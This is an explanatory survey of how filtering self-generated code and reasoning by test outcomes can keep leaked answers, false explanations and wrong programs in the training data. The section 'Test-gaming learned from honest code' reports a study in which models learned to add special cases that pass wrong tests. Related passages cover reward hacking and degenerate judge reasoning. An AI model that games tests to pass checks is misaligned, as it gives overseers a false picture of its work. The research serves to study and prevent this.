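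Training used 935 problems for the mathematics tests and 379 MBPP exercises for the programming tests. For MBPP, the "answer" was a reference solution, and a sample counted as correct if it passed the exercise's tests. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

| Test | Trained on rationales written without the answer | Trained on rationales written with the answer |
|---|---|---|
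| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| MBPP+ (Python, strict tests) | 68.3% | 58.8% |
| HumanEval+ (Python, strict tests) | 72.8% | 63.6% |

Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Its score did not change after fine-tuning on rationales it wrote unaided, but fell 16 points after fine-tuning on rationales it wrote after seeing the answer, even though all of these ended in a correct answer. The programming results are less precise. The loss on MBPP+ ranged from 5 to 12 points between runs, and the loss on HumanEval+ was only 1.6 times its standard error.

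Some of the hinted rationales for code showed signs that the model had seen the answer. In 13.0% of them, a word-for-word fragment of the reference solution appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 1.3% of the unaided ones. Length does not explain the difference in quality. When Lee and colleagues shortened the unaided rationales to the length of the hinted ones, the model trained on them still scored 70.7% on MBPP+, compared with 59.2% for the model trained on the hinted ones in the same runs.

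In mathematics, most of the harm came from asking the model to reach the answer it was shown. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, the drop in MATH-500 accuracy shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3. With two instructions that were worded more neutrally, it was about one point. Rationales that stated the answer near the beginning did the most harm, and deleting the line where the answer first appeared recovered 83% of the accuracy lost to them.

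When tested on MATH-500 without hints, the model trained on hinted rationales also wrote longer solutions than the model trained on unaided rationales. It failed to reach any answer within the limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other model. This may be because its training examples never showed how to search for an unknown answer.

### Telling the model to hide the answer

Despite this risk, developers use hinted rationales for software because unhinted ones yield so little data. *ACC* (Su, Fang and colleagues, 2026), short for Agent Context Compilation, describes an attempt to train a model to reason over very long inputs. The researchers collected successful runs by software agents, put the relevant source files into one long prompt, and asked a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to explain and write the patch. It succeeded only about 10% of the time, so they gave it the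 verified patch, asked for a step-by-step account of finding it, and told it not to reveal the patch directly.

DeepSeek-V3.2 reasons internally before writing a response. Su and colleagues discarded the internal reasoning because it often mentioned the patch the model had received, and kept the response as the rationale. They applied no further correctness filter, on the grounds that the patch was already verified, so every explanation went into the training set of 4,368 examples.

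The published example shows why a verified patch is not enough. The patch speeds up a quantum computing library by wrapping two additions in a setting called `evaluate(False)`. The rationale's diagnosis is that the two lines are slow because they lack `evaluate(False)`, which just restates the patch. The rationale ends with the remark that the fix "matches the ground-truth modification provided in the answer", so a model trained on it learns to mention an answer that it will not have.

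Removing such phrases would not remove the dependence on the answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured this dependence token by token:

A = average over t of [ H(rₜ | x, r₍<ₜ₎) − H(rₜ | x, y, r₍<ₜ₎) ]

H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. A large A means the answer made the rationale much easier to predict. On a scale from 0 to 100, strongly instructing the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in wording, from 41.9 to 40.5, but raised this dependence from 47.5 to 52.7. The paper attributes this to the model having to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it. Both measures were lower when the model first outlined the type of each step, without any results, and then wrote the rationale from the outline.

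Qwen3-8B's score on the AIME 2025 competition reportedly fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on hinted rationales. But the training data consisted of general chat questions with little advanced mathematics, so the change of subject probably caused part of the fall.

The clearest measurement of leaked answers comes from medicine. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) trained a small model on rationales from a larger model that had been given the correct diagnosis. The small model wrote "ground truth is", followed by a disease, in 33.9% of its own answers, although it had not been given a diagnosis. The disease was wrong in 89.1% of those cases. Deleting the phrase from the training data almost eliminated it from the model's answers and raised accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%.

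It is unknown whether ACC's rationales did similar harm. The full training set, which also covers web searches and databases, raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on MRCR, a long-context test, from 50.2 to 68.3. The software examples alone raised the MRCR score by 4.6 points but lowered the score on a second test, GraphWalks, by 19.3. The web search examples, whose rationales were written without hints, lowered the GraphWalks score even more, so hints are not the obvious cause. None of the tests involved repairing code.

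### Rationales built from debugging

Another way to get a rationale for a hard task is to let the model fail, show it the error messages, and record how it recovers. In *Synthesizing File-Level Data for Unit Test Generation*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for writing a file of unit tests for existing code. They had first considered showing DeepSeek-R1 human-written tests and asking for the reasoning behind them. Despite an instruction not to refer to those tests, the model's response included a plan to write a helper function "like the rotation function in the ground truth".

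Their alternative, Repo-Smith, starts without the human tests in the prompt:

1. DeepSeek-R1 reads the source code and writes a rationale and a test file.
2. The system runs the file and picks its worst defect, such as a crash, a failed test or code that no test reaches.
3. The model reasons about the defect and repairs the file.
4. The model merges the original reasoning and the debugging into one short rationale for the repaired file.
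5. The last three steps repeat up to five times.

The result is 74,518 examples. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them raised the pass rate of its tests from 25.0% to 36.2%, compared with 31.6% when the rationales were removed from the training data. On average, only 56.6% of the tests in a training file pass, but training on just the better 45,598 examples did not significantly change the model's pass rate.

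Repo-Smith avoids copying a human answer, but the merging step still uses hindsight. The prompt includes the finished tests and asks for reasoning that reads as if the model had started from the source code alone. If the model added a test case because a report showed an unreached line, the merged reasoning makes that case seem planned from the start.

In one experiment, Hua and colleagues came close to testing whether the rationale could have led to the tests. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the source code and the final merged rationale and had it rewrite the tests. The new tests covered 36.0% of the branches in the code, compared with 33.9% for its first attempts and 52.9% for the debugged files that the rationales are supposed to explain. Most of the improvement came from running the tests, and little of it carried over when the model had only the code and the rationale.

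### Whether the extra problems are worth it

The main experiment by Lee and colleagues used only problems that the model could also solve alone, so it did not test the best argument for hints, which is that they let a model learn from problems it would otherwise fail. They ran a second experiment that followed STaR more closely, by keeping the unaided rationales and adding hinted ones only for the problems that the model failed. Hinted rationales made up 45.8% of the data for Qwen3-8B, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was 91.2%, compared with 95.2% when they left the failed problems out. A weaker model, with 27.6% hinted data, scored 90.7% instead of 92.2%.

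This contradicts STaR's gain of almost four points on CommonsenseQA. The type of task may explain the difference. CommonsenseQA is multiple choice, and Lee and colleagues found no significant harm from hinted rationales on two multiple-choice tests, where the model picks an option with little derivation. STaR also used GPT-J, a much weaker model with more to gain from extra examples. Writing and repairing code is closer to the tasks where hints did harm, although the researchers tried this mixed training set only on mathematics.

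A developer who needs the hard problems can tell the model to derive the solution first and use the answer only at the end. In mathematics, this removed most of the loss, but that result also comes from problems the model could solve without help. On a bug it cannot solve, the model may be unable to derive a fix, and the sample then passes only because the patch was in the prompt.

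## How wrong reasoning passes a test filter

Wrong reasoning can also pass the filter when the model has never seen the answer. A **false positive** is a sample that the filter accepts even though its code or rationale is wrong. If the only test for `largest` is `[2, 7, 5]`, the buggy function passes, so the filter accepts it along with a rationale claiming that 0 is smaller than any number in a list. Adding a test with negative numbers removes that sample, but no test can remove the one that fixes the function and wrongly blames a skipped first element, because its code is correct.

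Better tests therefore solve only part of the problem. Whether repeated training improves the reasoning or makes it worse depends on how often code written after a wrong rationale passes the tests, compared with code written after a sound one.

### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

DeepMind's researchers built CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, for their system AlphaCode. The tests they collected had gaps because the competition website Codeforces does not show its longer tests in full, as *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) explains. They made new tests by altering existing inputs, and dropped evaluation problems whose tests covered too little. These steps cut the estimated rate of false positives from 62% to 4%. The researchers dropped only evaluation problems, so the rate for the training problems is probably higher.

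In 2023, the EvalPlus project added tests to the MBPP exercises. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, counts an average of 3.1 tests per exercise in the original and 105.4 in the extended version, MBPP+.

Adding tests does not always make a test set better, because large amounts of random input still miss special cases, as *AetherCode* (2025) points out. The paper recommends measuring test quality by the true positive rate, which is the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong programs that they reject. *CodeContests+* (2025) estimated both rates by running up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions on each of 10,166 problems.

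According to *CodeContests-O* (2026), the original CodeContests tests reject 81.5% of wrong programs, so nearly one in five passes. The larger test sets of CodeContests+ reject up to 89.4%, but they also reject more correct programs. CodeContests-O, which refines its tests using feedback, rejects 90.9% of wrong programs and accepts 89.4% of correct ones.

With an error rate of 10% or 20%, the share of wrong programs in the training set can be much higher, depending on how often the model is right. The table shows this share for two success rates, assuming that the tests accept every correct program.

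| Tests | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong share of training set, model right 50% of the time | Wrong share of training set, model right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 18.5% | 16% | 62% |
| CodeContests+ | 10.7% | 10% | 49% |
| CodeContests-O | 9.1% | 8% | 45% |

On hard problems, correct programs are so rare that even a small fraction of wrong programs passing the tests can outnumber them. This is a drawback of training only on problems that the model usually fails, as Ni and colleagues did. The calculation is rough, since a model's mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than those in the submissions used to measure how often the tests miss errors.

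Other training sets have similar gaps. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) documents wrong programs that pass the tests of TACO, another set of programming problems. For software agents, Zhang cites Rajan's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, which found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Near-perfect tests are possible but take expert work. AetherCode's tests, made by combining automatic generation with expert review, correctly classified every solution its developers had collected.

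### What weak tests did in a controlled experiment

To measure how weak tests affect a model, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small code model, on the same 250 MBPP exercises in two ways. One version rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed the extra MBPP+ tests. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps each time, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that gives every token of an answer the same credit.

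Before training, 15.3% of the model's programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, but not all of these programs were wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that were rewarded during training for passing the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed errors in 47.6%. Many of the others failed because of invalid test inputs, time limits or extra tests that rejected correct code. Comparing two test suites can therefore make the weaker one look worse than it is.

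The false positives were concentrated in the 77 exercises that the check before training had flagged. On those, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so false positives received all of the positive credit.

Even so, the weak tests did little measurable harm. On new exercises, the model trained with them scored only 0.20 percentage points lower, and Zhang could rule out with 95% confidence a loss of more than about 0.75 points. The share of false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Two other small models gave similar results.

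Zhang's experiment is evidence that weak tests do not quickly ruin a code model. When correct and wrong programs both pass, they earn the same reward, so training does not favor the wrong ones. But the trial was small, at 400 steps on short exercises. Zhang also measured only the programs, so the experiment does not show what happens to a rationale that justifies a wrong program and earns the same reward.

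### Correct programs with wrong explanations

To find out how often a correct program comes with a wrong explanation, researchers have to grade the two separately.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, collected 1,023 rationales with code from DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and an early Gemini reasoning model. The tasks were Python functions from real projects and requests for new features. Only 210 of the programs passed their tests. Of the correct programs, 11.9% came with an incorrect rationale, which the researchers attribute to the models' ability to correct a flawed step while writing the program. When the rationale was correct, 18.5% of the programs still contained errors, mostly because the model did not do what it had just written.

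A much higher figure comes from checking individual statements. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, studied 400 runs in which four open models tried to solve problems in real software projects. Two of the models were only a few months old. The study went through the reasoning in three steps:

1. A language model picked out every statement about the task that someone could check, such as what an existing function returns. There were 191 per run on average.
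2. An agent compared each statement with the original code and the documentation, without seeing the model's patch or the test results.
3. The researchers checked samples of this work by hand.

At least 9.6% of the statements were false, or about 18 per run. The error rate was lower for statements about what the task required (5.5%) than for those about how the existing code worked (13.5%) or how a fix would work (14.7%).

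The models solved the task in 212 runs, and 96.7% of these runs contained at least one false statement. An outcome filter would have kept all 212. Many of the false statements did no harm, because the model corrected itself later or the patch did not depend on them.

False statements mattered more in the failed runs, where the researchers traced 127 of the 188 incorrect patches to one or more of them. In one case, a model claimed that the code already handled every numbered email field, when it handled only the first two. When the researchers corrected such a statement just before the model submitted its patch, the model fixed the related defect 89.0% of the time. But only about one in 26 false statements in the failed runs caused a defect.

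The tests mostly catch the few false statements that the code depends on. The rest, like the false claim about loops in `largest`, stay in the training data.

The difference between 11.9% and 96.7% comes largely from what the researchers counted. The first study judged whether a rationale as a whole was correct, while the second counted any run with at least one false statement. Almost none of the long rationales that agents write would count as sound if every step had to be true. For training, a more useful measure is whether the share of false statements rises or falls.

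### How the odds change from round to round

The effect of the filter over several rounds is easier to follow with odds, the number of sound rationales for each unsound one. If s is again the share of sound rationales, and a and b are the pass rates after sound and unsound ones, then

odds after filtering = (s·a) / ((1 − s)·b) = [s / (1 − s)] · (a / b)

Suppose that the fine-tuned model writes sound rationales exactly as often as they appear in its training set, and that a and b stay the same. Then every round multiplies the odds by a/b, and after n rounds

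oddsₙ = odds₀ · (a / b)ⁿ

The table starts with 30% sound rationales, close to the share that Ni and colleagues found before training. The pass rates are assumptions.

| a | b | a/b | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 56% | 79% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 27% | 24% | 17% |

The loop improves the reasoning if code passes more often after sound rationales than after unsound ones, and worsens it if the reverse is true.

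An unsound rationale can lead to a higher pass rate than a sound one. Consider a function that counts the days between two dates without using a library. One rationale claims that every year has 365 days, which leads to short, simple code. Another handles leap years correctly, including the exceptions at the turn of most centuries, which leaves more room for mistakes in the code. If none of the tests includes a 29 February, code based on the false rationale passes more often. Adding a single test that spans a leap day would reverse this.

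Weak tests move a/b closer to 1 even when they don't reverse it. Let m be the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. If code is correct with probability c after some kind of rationale, and the tests accept all correct code, it passes with probability

c + (1 − c)·m

Suppose code is correct 60% of the time after a sound rationale and 10% of the time after an unsound one. With perfect tests, code written after a sound rationale is 6 times as likely to pass as code written after an unsound one. This ratio falls to 2.5 with tests that accept 18.5% of wrong programs, like those of CodeContests, and to 3.5 with the 9.1% of CodeContests-O. Better tests therefore filter out more unsound rationales, but only those that produce wrong programs.

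A rising pass rate does not show whether the reasoning is getting better or worse. The model's overall pass rate is s·a + (1 − s)·b. It rises from 32% to 52% in two rounds in the first row of the table, and from 67.0% to 67.6% in the last row, even though the reasoning there gets worse. Filtering always favours whichever kind of rationale passes more often, so under these assumptions the pass rate can never fall.

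*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a related result for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on answers that a program can check. Rising rewards can hide a growing share of wrongly accepted answers, and the training records cannot show which answers those are. Someone has to bring in information from outside the training loop, for example by grading a sample of rationales.

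Real training is slower than the formula predicts. Ten rounds of NExT multiplied the odds of a correct bug explanation by only about 2.4. With a/b at 3, a single round should have done more. There are several possible reasons:

- Fine-tuning moves the model only part of the way toward its training set.
- The raters judged explanations of problems that were not in the training set.
- a/b may have been only slightly above 1.
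- a and b change during training. As the model learns to solve the training problems, both approach 1, the filter rejects almost nothing, and the odds stop moving.

### When the theory guarantees improvement

The odds calculation takes a and b as given. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, studied where an advantage for correct reasoning could come from, and proved when a loop like STaR improves. In their model, an answer takes N steps. At each step, the language model chooses one of M possible lines, only one of which is correct. It chooses the correct one with probability

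(1 + (M − 1)·δ) / M

If δ is 0, the model guesses at random, and as δ approaches 1, it is almost always right. The proof assumes that fine-tuning copies the kept samples exactly and that each step depends only on the line before it.

The smallest case has two steps with two options each. Suppose δ is 0.2 at both steps, so the model gets each one right 60% of the time. The answer is right if both steps are correct or both are wrong, so the chance of a right answer is 0.6 after a correct first step (a) and 0.4 after a wrong one (b). One round multiplies the odds of a correct first step by a/b, which is 1.5, and raises its share from 60% to 69%. The second step improves too, so a/b grows, and the share rises to 84% and then 96% in the next two rounds.

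The general theorem has three cases:

- If the model does better than chance at every step, each round improves every step, and wrong reasoning gradually disappears from the training data.
- If the model is guessing at exactly one step, the other steps provide enough information to improve that one in the first round, and after that everything improves.
- If the model is guessing at two or more steps, nothing improves.

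This result is stronger than the odds formula because it doesn't assume that a is larger than b. That follows from the model being better than chance and from how the steps are linked. Chang and colleagues tested the theory with GPT-2 and two other small models on tasks such as converting decimal numbers to binary. The share of wrong reasoning in the training data fell from round to round, as predicted.

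When two steps started at chance, accuracy rose somewhat, although the theorem predicts no change. The fine-tuned models had exaggerated the most common patterns in their training data, which helped because those patterns were correct. The same tendency could reinforce a wrong explanation if that explanation were the most common.

The theory's most important assumption for code is that each step depends only on the line before it. To test the theory, the researchers had to hide everything except the previous line from the language models. But a code model normally sees the task as well as its own rationale, so it can write a correct program after a wrong explanation.

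Chang and colleagues worked out what happens in the two-step case if the second step can depend on the question as well as the first step. After one round, the model always gives the right answer, whatever it wrote in the first step, so a and b are both 1. The filter then discards nothing, and the wrong first steps stay in the training data in every later round. The researchers argue that real models rely mostly on their recent steps and so come close to the assumption that the second step depends only on the first.

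That argument looks doubtful for easy programming exercises. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B with its reasoning on and off. The table shows the average success rate over five runs.

| Tasks | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP Pro (exercises) | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| HumanEval Pro (exercises) | 71.1% | 76.5% |
| BugsInPy (bugs in real projects) | 3.5% | 7.9% |

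On the exercises, the model usually succeeds without writing any rationale, so it could probably often succeed after writing a wrong one. On real bugs, reasoning more than doubles the success rate, which suggests the content of the rationale matters more there. The experiment did not compare sound rationales with unsound ones, so it gives no direct estimate of a or b.

Huang and colleagues also cut stored rationales in half and had Qwen3-32B write new code from the first half alone. This caused no statistically significant drop in correctness compared with using the whole rationale. The second half of a rationale may therefore often have little effect on whether the code passes, so the filter can do little to remove false statements there.

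### Better reasoning from rewarding answers

The best evidence that outcome filters favour correct reasoning comes from mathematics. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved a result for GRPO that depends on the same comparison of a and b. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average credit is

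- sound rationale: (1 − s)·(a − b) / σ
- unsound rationale: −s·(a − b) / σ

Suppose 30% of sampled rationales are sound (s = 0.3), and answers pass the tests 60% of the time when the rationale is sound (a = 0.6) and 20% of the time when it is unsound (b = 0.2). GRPO then gives sound rationales an average credit of +0.60 and unsound ones −0.26. If b is 0.7 instead, the credits become −0.15 and +0.06. GRPO therefore reinforces unsound rationales when they pass more often than sound ones, even though it also learns from failed answers.

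Wen and colleagues assume that a is larger than b, on the grounds that models pick up a strong sense of logic from their original training data. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail, and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning. The theorem supports their conclusion only as far as the assumption holds, so most of the support has to come from the experiments.

In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers. Earlier research had suggested that this kind of training adds little new ability, because the untrained model catches up if it gets enough attempts. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's correct answers were lucky, so they counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. A smaller model graded the reasoning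 several times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the untrained model caught up with the trained model when only the answers counted. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The difference was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on a set with many physics problems.

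Wen and colleagues also repeated the training to see when the reasoning improved. Among correct answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the first steps onward. But after 180 steps, when nearly every answer to the easier training questions was right, a substantial share of the responses to them still contained flawed reasoning. The odds formula predicts this when a and b both approach 1.

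These results make it plausible that outcome filters can improve reasoning about code, but Wen and colleagues tested only mathematics, and the effect is probably weaker for code. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which is hard to guess, and as in STaR's arithmetic, a mistake in the working usually changes the answer. When a model writes a program after an explanation, it attempts the problem a second time, so the program depends less on the explanation.

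### Right verdicts with worse reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found the opposite effect in generative reward models, which are language models that compare two responses to a prompt, list reasons and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train other models. The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, trained its reward models on human preferences covering general conversation, science, code and languages other than English.

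The researchers split human experts' explanations of their choices into separate points and measured what share of these points the judge also found, which they call rationale consistency. They trained one version with a reward for the right verdict only. For the other, they multiplied this reward by a score for matching the human reasons, so a right verdict with poor reasons received little reward.

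| | Untrained | Reward for verdict only | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general test | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

During training, the two versions earned almost the same reward for their verdicts, so a developer watching only that reward would not have noticed the difference. The judge trained on verdicts alone stopped citing specific evidence and made vague claims instead, such as saying that the code had a logical error without saying where. The researchers call this rationale degeneration. They argue that training favours easier cues because checking the evidence takes effort and barely improves the chance of a correct verdict.

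A judge that picks between two responses at random is right half the time. If unsound reasons lead to the right choice at least that often, b is at least 0.5 and a/b is at most 2. A random program, by contrast, almost never passes a test, so the result is most relevant to easy coding tasks, where the model can write a passing program whatever its rationale contains.

The measure also differs from soundness, because a judge that gives true reasons the human expert did not mention scores low. But the rise in one-sided praise does not depend on agreement with the expert, and it is the clearest sign that the reasoning got worse.

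Rewarding outcomes can also leave the quality of explanations roughly unchanged. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to explain which features led to a decision, and a program could score each explanation exactly. Training on that score raised it from 0.731 to 0.871, averaged over two runs. Training on outcomes alone left it at 0.714, a difference within the margin of error. In 137 of the 150 training steps, the outcome reward gave the model nothing to learn from.

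### Test-gaming learned from honest code

The evidence closest to self-training on code comes from *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). The researchers wanted to know whether a model could learn to game tests from examples in which the code never does so. They used simple programming problems with the tests included in the prompt, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, a program had to contain a special case for the wrong one. The experiment had four steps:

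1. Tell GPT-4o-mini to make sure its code passes the tests, even if that requires special cases. With this prompt, it gamed the tests in 28% of its answers.
2. Sample ten answers per problem and keep only honest ones. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers removed two or three cases that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. Remove the instruction to pass the tests from the prompt, and fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the examples, including their reasoning.
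4. Measure how often the new model games the tests on other problems of the same type.

After fine-tuning, the model gamed the tests more often, although no program in its training set did so. The likely cause is the reasoning in that set. The model mentioned the tests in half of the kept rationales and stated an intention to pass them in 32%. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly expected 20 for the input 10, 20, 0. The model considered adding a special case for this test, then decided to "implement the correct logic first" and wrote a correct program. The sample passed the filter, so fine-tuning made both the correct program and the idea of adding a special case more probable.

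The result depends on the third step, since test-gaming fell when the researchers kept the original instruction in the training prompt. An ordinary loop that uses the same prompt for sampling and training therefore probably would not produce this effect. But changing the prompt is common. STaR deletes the hint before training, and some developers sample with detailed instructions and then train without them.

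The same examples affected other models differently. Test-gaming rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had gamed the tests often from the start. For these two, the honest code in the examples apparently had more effect than the suspicious reasoning. In every model, though, training without the instruction led to more test-gaming than training with it.

Unlike the work on mathematics and reward models, this experiment studied code directly, but it was small and covered only one type of problem. The researchers also had not trained a model on the same programs without the rationales, which would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models game tests.

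## When the model writes its own tests and answer keys

The training loops described so far need problems that come with tests, and such problems are scarce. ReST-EM had 2,342 of them for coding, and its models overfitted in the second round. A model can write 100,000 new problems, but nobody has written tests for them, so developers often have the model write the tests too. The loop then runs without human answers, but one misunderstanding can produce both a wrong program and a test that expects the wrong result.

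### How models write tests

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on code and tests that it had written itself. One round of their method, Sol-Ver, goes like this:

1. The model reads a snippet of open-source code and makes up a programming problem inspired by it. This produced 103,280 different problems.
2. It writes several programs for each problem, with its reasoning in the comments.
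3. It writes test inputs, works out the expected output for each input several times, and takes the most common answer.
4. If a program passes all the tests for its problem, the program and the tests both go into the training set.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model on this set, then train it further to prefer the accepted programs and tests over rejected ones.

In the first round, 45% of the problems had a program that passed all the tests. Over three rounds, pass@1 rose from 38.6% to 41.0% on MBPP and from 18.2% to 27.2% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems. Most of that gain came in the first round. The tests improved more than the programs, with the share of correct expected outputs on LiveCodeBench rising from 20.1% to 41.5%. One of the made-up problems is to find the number of whole minutes in a number of seconds. For 3,781 seconds, the model's expected output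 was 3 minutes in the first round, 61 in the second and 63, the right answer, in the third.

This success is surprising because the tests were poor at the start. When Lin and colleagues used the untrained model's tests to choose among its programs for MBPP, the pass rate fell from 38.6% to 35.0%. Unlike choosing among programs, training can skip every problem on which the programs and tests disagree. When the researchers also accepted programs that passed only some of the tests, they had twice as many training pairs, but pass@1 on MBPP after the first round was 36.0% instead of 40.8%.

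Tests can also check some answers that are not programs. In *VERSE* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), two code models with about seven billion parameters write checks for many kinds of task, including explaining code. To check an explanation, the model writes a new function from it, and a script compares the new function with the original on a few inputs. Such tests of the explanation itself are rare. But in the published example, the prompt also contains the original function, so the model could write a matching function even if the explanation is vague or false.

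For each of 100,000 tasks, the model wrote 20 responses and 20 checks. In its basic form, the score of a response is

score = (share of responses that behave the same way) × (share of checks that the response passes)

The full version gives the checks more weight when they seem reliable. The highest-scoring response goes into the training set. Jiang and colleagues report an average improvement of 7.6% across models, languages and tasks. Both parts of the score are higher for whatever the model writes most often. Suppose 14 of the 20 responses and 14 of the 20 checks are based on the same misreading of a task, and the rest are based on the correct reading. The misreading scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the correct reading 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

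In *UnitCoder*, Ma, Shao and colleagues (2025) took Python functions from a large public collection and had a 70-billion-parameter model read each function and write tests for it. They had first fine-tuned this model on 1,140 functions with human-written tests. If a function failed its tests, another model rewrote it until it passed. A further model then added comments and a docstring, a short description at the top of a function. This produced more than 500,000 programs for training smaller models.

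On functions known to be correct, only 80% to 84% of the generated tests were right, and a wrong test can lead the repair model to break a working function. The table shows what each step contributed when Ma and colleagues fine-tuned InternLM2.5-7B, an open model. All versions also used a general set of coding examples.

| Functions in the training data | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
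| Unchecked | 61.0% | 62.3% | 31.1% |
| Repaired until they passed the generated tests | 61.6% | 61.1% | 35.2% |
| Same, with comments, docstrings and a consistent style | 67.1% | 66.2% | 39.3% |

The tests helped on BigCodeBench, whose problems use many software libraries, and made little difference on the other two benchmarks. The comments, docstrings and restyling helped on all three, although no test checked what the comments and docstrings said.

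### When code and tests share an error

Suppose a model misreads a specification 20% of the time when it writes code and 20% of the time when it writes tests, always in the same way. The tests accept a program if both follow the same reading. If the two misreadings are independent, code and tests are both right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The tests therefore accept 68% of programs, and 4/68, or 5.9%, of those are wrong.

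These errors would be correlated if the code and its tests shared a reading because the same model wrote both. In the extreme case, they always share a reading, so every sample passes and 20% of the training set is wrong, as it would be without a filter. The middle row of the table assumes that they share a reading half the time and are independent otherwise.

| Code and tests share one reading | Samples accepted | Wrong share of accepted samples |
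|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 5.9% |
| In half of the cases | 84% | 14.3% |
| Always | 100% | 20% |

The filter accepts more samples as the errors become more correlated, so a rising acceptance rate is no sign of progress here either.

*DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a public dataset that StarCoder2, a 15-billion-parameter model, had built from its own code and tests. A 236-billion-parameter model judged only 48% of the answers correct. The larger model also makes mistakes, and some wrong answers may have passed because the tests were too easy. Still, passing a self-written test was weak evidence that a program was correct.

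Writing more tests helps only in some cases. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a large number of generated tests will favour a right program over a wrong one. Let p be the share of generated tests that are right, f the chance that the wrong program passes a right test, and g the chance that it passes a wrong test. The right program wins, given enough tests, if and only if

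μ = p·(1 − f) − (1 − p)·g > 0

With m tests, the chance that it does not win is at most about exp(−μ²m/8). The proof assumes that the model draws each test independently and that a correct program fails every incorrect test.

Suppose the wrong program and the wrong tests share a misreading of the problem, so f is 0 and g is 1. Then μ = 2p − 1. If the model misreads the problem in 20% of its attempts, μ is 0.6, and a hundred tests reduce the chance of failure to about 1%. If the model misreads it in 90% of its attempts, μ is −0.8, and each additional test makes the wrong program more likely to win.

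Extra tests and a majority vote can therefore remove nearly all the errors when a model with a 20% misreading rate misreads every problem in a fifth of its attempts. They remove none when the 20% comes from misreading the same fifth of the problems in every attempt.

Generated tests can replace existing ones when the model that writes them is good enough. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write tests, using known tests to decide which of its tests to reward. They then used its tests to train a different model, which improved about as much as it did with the known tests. Because the first model's training relied on known tests, this result doesn't carry over to a model that has only its own tests to learn from.

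### Tests written after the code

A model is especially likely to repeat an error in its tests if it has just written the faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. Each model wrote ten programs for each task in three sets of Python problems.
2. The researchers kept programs that gave wrong results, dropped those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and chose the one per task whose fault was hardest to catch.
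3. The same model wrote tests in one of two ways: in the same conversation, after the faulty program, or in a new conversation that contained only the task description.
4. A fault counted as caught if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

Tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone caught 25%. The gap ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points across all five models. Asking the model to reason step by step before writing tests did not help.

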